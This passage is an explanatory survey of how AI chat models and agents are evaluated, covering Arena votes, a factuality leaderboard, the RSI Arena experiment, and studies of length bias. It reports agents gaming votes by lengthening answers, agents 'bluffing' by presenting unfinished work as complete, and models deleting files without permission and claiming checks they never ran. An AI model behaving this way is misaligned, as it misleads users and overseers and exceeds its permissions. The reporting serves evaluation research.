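Surge AI takes a much harsher view. The company reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The blog index Plushcap lists its post as *LMArena is a cancer on AI* and dates it to December 2025. In one of the post's two examples, the winning answer places a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, but she says it when she arrives in Oz. In the other, the winner claims that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches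 and the round one about 64, so a recipe for one would make far too much or too little batter for the other.

These are real errors, but the 52% is hard to interpret because Surge AI does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties. If the judges had to pick one of two answers, choosing at random would have produced about 50% disagreement, so the figure would mean that Arena's votes contain almost no information. If they could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", random choices would have produced much more disagreement, and 52% would be less damning. The founding paper's experts disagreed with the crowd only 17% to 27% of the time. Surge AI also treats disagreement as error under the heading "52% Wrong", although sensible people can prefer different answers.

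Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial reason to argue that unpaid volunteers do it badly. For example, Surge AI's generalist and expert raters did blind comparisons of answers to 1,276 tasks for Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 model. Like Arena, this tests which of two answers people prefer, so the company's objection is mainly to who votes on Arena and how carefully. It offers no measurement to support its claim that voters spend two seconds on an answer.

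In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that combines votes with checks of factual accuracy. Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, the system extracts claims that can be verified on the web and checks each with several verifiers. An extended Bradley–Terry model combines these labels with the votes. Factuality has a default weight of 25%, which Arena considers enough to keep an inaccurate model from the top. A model that makes no false claims but is otherwise unhelpful cannot reach the top either.

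The 25% is a judgement about how much accuracy should matter, not an estimate of how much it matters to users. Arena concedes that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful. A wrong middle initial in a biography and a wrong dose of medicine are both false claims, but only the wrong dose is likely to hurt someone. The checks cover only claims that can be verified online, so they do little to catch flawed arguments or bad plans. Still, they provide information that many voters evidently do not gather themselves.

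### RSI Arena

In an October 2026 experiment, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared votes with benchmark results for ten assistants, each trained by a different leading AI model. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors.) These AI agents all started from the same raw 30-billion-parameter language model from NVIDIA, which could not yet end its answers. Each had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and a $300 budget for running the agent itself, and chose its own training data and methods. The instructions named no benchmark but told the agents that people would judge the results.

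The researchers ran the finished models on 20 benchmarks. To put scores on a common scale, they compared each one with the raw model's score and with that of NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself had built from the same starting point:

progress = 100 × (model − raw model) / (NVIDIA Instruct − raw model)

A model's overall progress is the median over 12 capability benchmarks. People rated the models in a separate blind arena, held online and at COLM, a research conference on language models. The researchers accepted a vote only after enough time had passed to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks. Filtering left 1,291 of 1,685 votes, and the ratings use the 795 that did not involve web search. The main version of the ratings uses style control to adjust for length and formatting. Huang and colleagues say style control has been Arena's default view since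 May 2025.

| Model trained by | Benchmark progress | Style-controlled rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 887 |
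| NVIDIA Instruct (reference) | 100% | 1,094 |

Benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings before style control and 0.72 after it, close to the 0.72 and 0.75 that Compar:IA's raw ranking reached on two broad benchmarks. Voters and benchmarks agree more than chance would explain, but the estimate is rough because it covers only ten models, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.94. It also depends heavily on the Astra-trained model, which leads both columns. Without that model, the style-controlled correlation falls to about 0.6 (calculated from the table's rounded figures), which is too low to rule out chance with nine models.

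The median length of a model's answers predicted its raw rating about as well, with a correlation of 0.78. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. That share rose from 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times the length of the other to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times the length. Careless reading is unlikely to be the main reason, since these voters had passed checks that ordinary Arena visitors don't face.

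Controlling for style only lowers the correlation with length to 0.72. The models that wrote more may also have been better in ways that voters noticed, or the adjustment may be too small, because the estimated length coefficient was imprecise and its interval included zero. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Why the benchmarks and the voters part

Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each method evaluates models. Most benchmarks test one skill and require the answer in a fixed format, while people judged whole answers to their own questions and preferred complete, detailed ones. Reasoning at length and then giving a short final answer can therefore raise a model's benchmark score but lose it votes.

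The clearest case is the Muse-trained model, which voters ranked eighth out of ten even though it scored 66.7 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, against 21.7 for NVIDIA Instruct with its reasoning mode off. The Muse-trained model had learned to write long chains of reasoning, which the arena hid from voters. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the whole length limit and the arena had to prompt it for a conclusion. Across all ten models, ratings had almost no correlation with AIME scores (0.10) and a slightly negative one with scores on another mathematics competition (−0.30).

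Voters had reason to complain about this model, since reasoning that never reaches an answer does not help the user. They also ranked the DeepSeek-trained model last, although it had improved as much on benchmarks as the Gemini-trained model, which ranked three places higher. A fifth of the DeepSeek-trained model's answers were under 150 characters, a problem that multiple-choice tests do not detect.

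Low agreement between votes and benchmarks does not necessarily count against the votes, because benchmarks can fail too. The Step-trained model, for example, scored 2.3 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, largely because it left out the required "Answer:" line in 1,504 of 1,584 responses. A person could have read those responses without trouble.

WildBench, in which a language model grades chat answers, matched the human ratings best, with a correlation of 0.95. People and LLM judges both like length and formatting, so their agreement may reflect that shared taste as well as the quality of the answers. LLM judges also have biases that people lack. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

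### What the agents did with the votes

In the second stage of RSI Arena, each agent received the 213 to 276 battles its model had played, with the question, both answers and the vote for each. It then had three more days to improve the model. A new round of votes followed, with NVIDIA Instruct as the common reference.

Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in style-controlled rating, and the median gain was 28 points. The median gain in benchmark progress was only 2 points. Across the ten models, the two changes were nearly uncorrelated (−0.19), and the correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled rating fell from 0.72 to 0.30.

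The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 points with voters, by far the most, as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points. Voters were probably right to prefer the new version to one that gave one-line replies to real questions, so the benchmarks may have missed a large improvement. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters, but its benchmark progress fell by 18 points, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring software reads. It also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of such compliance, rose from 2.6 to 24.5, but its human rating did not reflect this change.

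One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and rewrote its system prompt and training answers to produce longer responses. Another selected model versions with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did. Other agents found substantive faults in the same records, such as needless refusals, repetition and answers that stopped too early, and trained their models to avoid them.

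Models could succeed without writing longer answers. The Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The Astra-trained model cut its median answer length from 519 tokens to 305 and was still level with NVIDIA Instruct after style control. In a short extra round of direct battles, however, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of 65 against the Astra-trained model and lost 18. Whether the two models are equally useful therefore depends on whether NVIDIA Instruct's style is part of its usefulness.

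The experiment shows that a model can please voters much more without getting better at anything the benchmarks measure. It does not isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents also had three extra days and more computing time, and the second arena had different questions. Each agent also ran only once.

### What people say they want and what they reward

Another way to judge a vote is by the voter's own standards. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues used the PRISM dataset, whose participants first rated the importance of various qualities in a chat model's answers. On average, they rated helpfulness 90 out of 100, factual accuracy 89, good writing 87 and safety 81. They then scored answers from up to four models to the same prompt from 1 to 100.

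The researchers measured twelve features of each answer and estimated how ratings changed with each feature. They compared answers to the same prompt and accounted for which model wrote them. Some features were rough stand-ins for the qualities in the survey. The table shows six of the twelve.

| Feature | Change in rating per standard deviation | Stand-in for a surveyed quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
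| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Good writing |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 | Safety |

Length had the strongest association of all, although the survey didn't ask about it. The effect is moderate compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers to a typical prompt. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the length estimate was only 1.84 points, but still clearly above zero.

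The study's proxies are too crude to support the conclusion that people claim to value accuracy but really reward length. The proxy for accuracy counts numbers and capitalised words, which a fluent error can contain as easily as a fact, and it hardly matched participants' impressions of accuracy. Those impressions followed length more closely, with longer answers tending to seem more factual and informative. Nobody independently checked the answers for accuracy, so the study can't establish whether the longer ones really were more factual.

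Stated priorities matched the ratings better when Chen and colleagues measured each quality through other participants' impressions. People who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong in it. The ratings therefore reflected what people said they wanted, as far as they could perceive it. This evidence is limited because a model that only seems accurate would benefit in the same way.

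Among participants who left written comments, the researchers' coding rules detected at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% and at least one for shorter answers from 7%. Both figures are probably underestimates because the rules missed most indirect requests.

### When users want opposite things

Averaging votes can also hide that users want opposite things. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 English-language Arena votes on creative and everyday requests that did not depend on technical accuracy. Voters had picked a winner in 78.8% of these battles, but two annotators who reviewed a random sample of 50 found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases, so losing a vote on such prompts rarely means an answer was useless.

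The researchers then gave GPT-4o each prompt with its two answers and asked it for reasons someone might prefer either one. The reasons for preferring the winners were much the same as those for preferring the losers. Some voters seemed to want long, detailed answers, while others wanted short, direct ones. Automatically sorting the reasons into two groups produced groups that were essentially unrelated to winning or losing.

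This is weaker evidence of conflict than it may seem, because the voters never gave their reasons and GPT-4o had to guess them. The sorting method could also have grouped the reasons by topic and missed a modest overall preference, such as the preference for length that other studies find. Jia and colleagues provide better evidence. They ranked models using a reward model that takes a user's criteria into account. When they switched the criterion from long answers to short ones, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.83, where −1 is an exact reversal. About nine in ten pairs of models reversed order.

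Suppose that 60% of voters want detail and 40% want brevity, and that two models differ only in how detailed their answers are. The more detailed model wins 60% of the votes and leads by about 70 points of Arena Score. The leaderboard ranks it higher, but two in five readers would be happier with the other model. Collecting more votes would make the size of the lead more certain, but those readers would still be happier with the lower-ranked model.

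### Measures that do not rest on a vote

Battles are poorly suited to work that takes an AI system many steps, such as repairing a program or assembling a financial report. Scale AI's Showdown collects votes during ordinary use, but people still choose between two answers. Arena dropped that choice for its ranking of agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or web search to carry out a job.

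Arena calls its method "causal tracing". Agent Arena assigns each session's main model at random, records what happens, and compares the results:

net improvement = average outcome with the model − average outcome with the baseline mix of models

If users confirmed success in 66% of tasks with one model and 60% with the baseline mix, for instance, the model would score +6 points on that signal. Random assignment matters because people who chose their own model might give the hardest jobs to the one they trusted most, and that model would then look worse than it is. The original version of the leaderboard averaged five signals:

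- confirmed success: the user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task
- praise against complaint: whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint
- steerability: whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix something after a correction
- command-line recovery: how many further commands the agent needed to recover from its own error
- tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist

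An update in November 2026 revised these signals and added an Agent Arena Index.

The five signals tie the evaluation more closely to finished work. People using an agent usually have a job they need done. In one week, they gave Arena's agents 160,480 tasks and downloaded results more than 50,000 times. Someone who opens a spreadsheet the agent made has more to judge by than someone who has skimmed two chat answers.

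The first three signals still depend on what the user thinks, and random assignment does not stop a charming agent from getting more praise. The other two come from the computer's records, so a pleasant manner cannot change them, but an agent can run every command correctly and still deliver the wrong report. None of the five is based on comparing the finished work with an independent standard. Arena describes a pattern it calls "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. If the user does not notice and clicks "approve", the task counts as a success.

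Approval at the end of a session also comes too early to measure lasting satisfaction. The *Science* study of flattering chatbots showed that people can like advice that harms them, so a user who sincerely says "this is exactly what I needed" may later change their mind. An arena could ask consenting users a few days later whether the code still worked or the advice had turned out well, and compare their answers with their original votes.

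Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, measures how well models act in line with what people intend, based on the agent's conduct instead of the user's reaction. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and Arena reports that newer generations of models do better. Arena produced these results itself and is paid for evaluations by the industry they cover. It also reports failures, though. Even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have performed checks that they had never run. A voter reading two polished answers would have little chance of catching such a false claim, but someone reading the session log could check whether the model had done what it claimed.
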